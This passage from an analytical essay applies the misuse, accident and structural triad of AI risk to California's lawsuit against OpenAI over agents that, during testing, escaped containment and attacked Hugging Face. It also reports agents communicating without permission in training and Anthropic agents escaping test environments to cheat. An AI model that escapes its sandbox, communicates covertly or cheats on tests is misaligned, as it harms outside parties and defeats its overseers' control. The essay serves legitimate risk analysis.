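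Greenblatt adds that OpenAI later said agents had been communicating without permission during training since May. This supports California's argument if OpenAI knew about it before July, or would have known with reasonable monitoring. But California is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so foreseeability may play a different role than in a negligence case.

The state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, the surrender of profits from the alleged practices, and a court order requiring OpenAI to change those practices. A single lawsuit can therefore follow both the rule for assigning responsibility, through the penalties, and the rule for improving the system, through the order.

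OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. His reply comes close to describing a structural risk, and some evidence supports it. The Decoder notes that Anthropic has reported incidents in which its agents escaped their test environments to cheat, and that METR has documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving across the major companies.

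Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test gives different results for this attack and for the wider risk. Hugging Face would not have suffered this attack if OpenAI alone had kept its agents contained, so changing one company's behavior would have been enough. But other companies run similar tests with similar models, and the risk from those tests would remain even if OpenAI were perfectly careful. Pusateri's point is therefore a better argument for rules that bind every developer than for excusing OpenAI. It may even hurt OpenAI in court, because OpenAI could foresee a danger that every major lab has identified.

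### Why keep the three labels?

Despite these problems, there is a good practical case for the triad. Much of the trouble arises when someone has to choose a single label after a disaster. A planner can instead use the three labels beforehand as a checklist, where it does no harm if a danger appears under more than one heading.

The three categories also call for action by different people. Companies that control access to a model can help prevent misuse, as can the police. Engineers and testers can help prevent accidents. Structural risks need legislators, regulators or agreements between competitors, because a company or country that acts alone may achieve little. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore wanted social scientists and historians to join the discussion, since many of them study how bad outcomes come about without anyone wanting them. A planner preparing for another test like OpenAI's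 would need different people to answer each of three questions: who might deliberately turn such agents on an outside company, how the agents might escape unprompted, and what pressure there is to run the test before it is ready.

More exact schemes exist, but they are harder to remember. The MIT coders recorded the entity, intent and timing of each risk separately, so that one label didn't have to cover different questions. A minister with little time for the subject is unlikely to use their codes. Reason's Swiss cheese drawing also lost much of its detail, but most of its users still understood that they should fix gaps in their defences.

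The three categories also correct two natural mistakes. Byrnes found that newcomers kept assuming that an AI catastrophe needs a villain. The term "accident", despite its flaws, makes clear that it doesn't, and "structural" adds that a catastrophe may not need a malfunction either.
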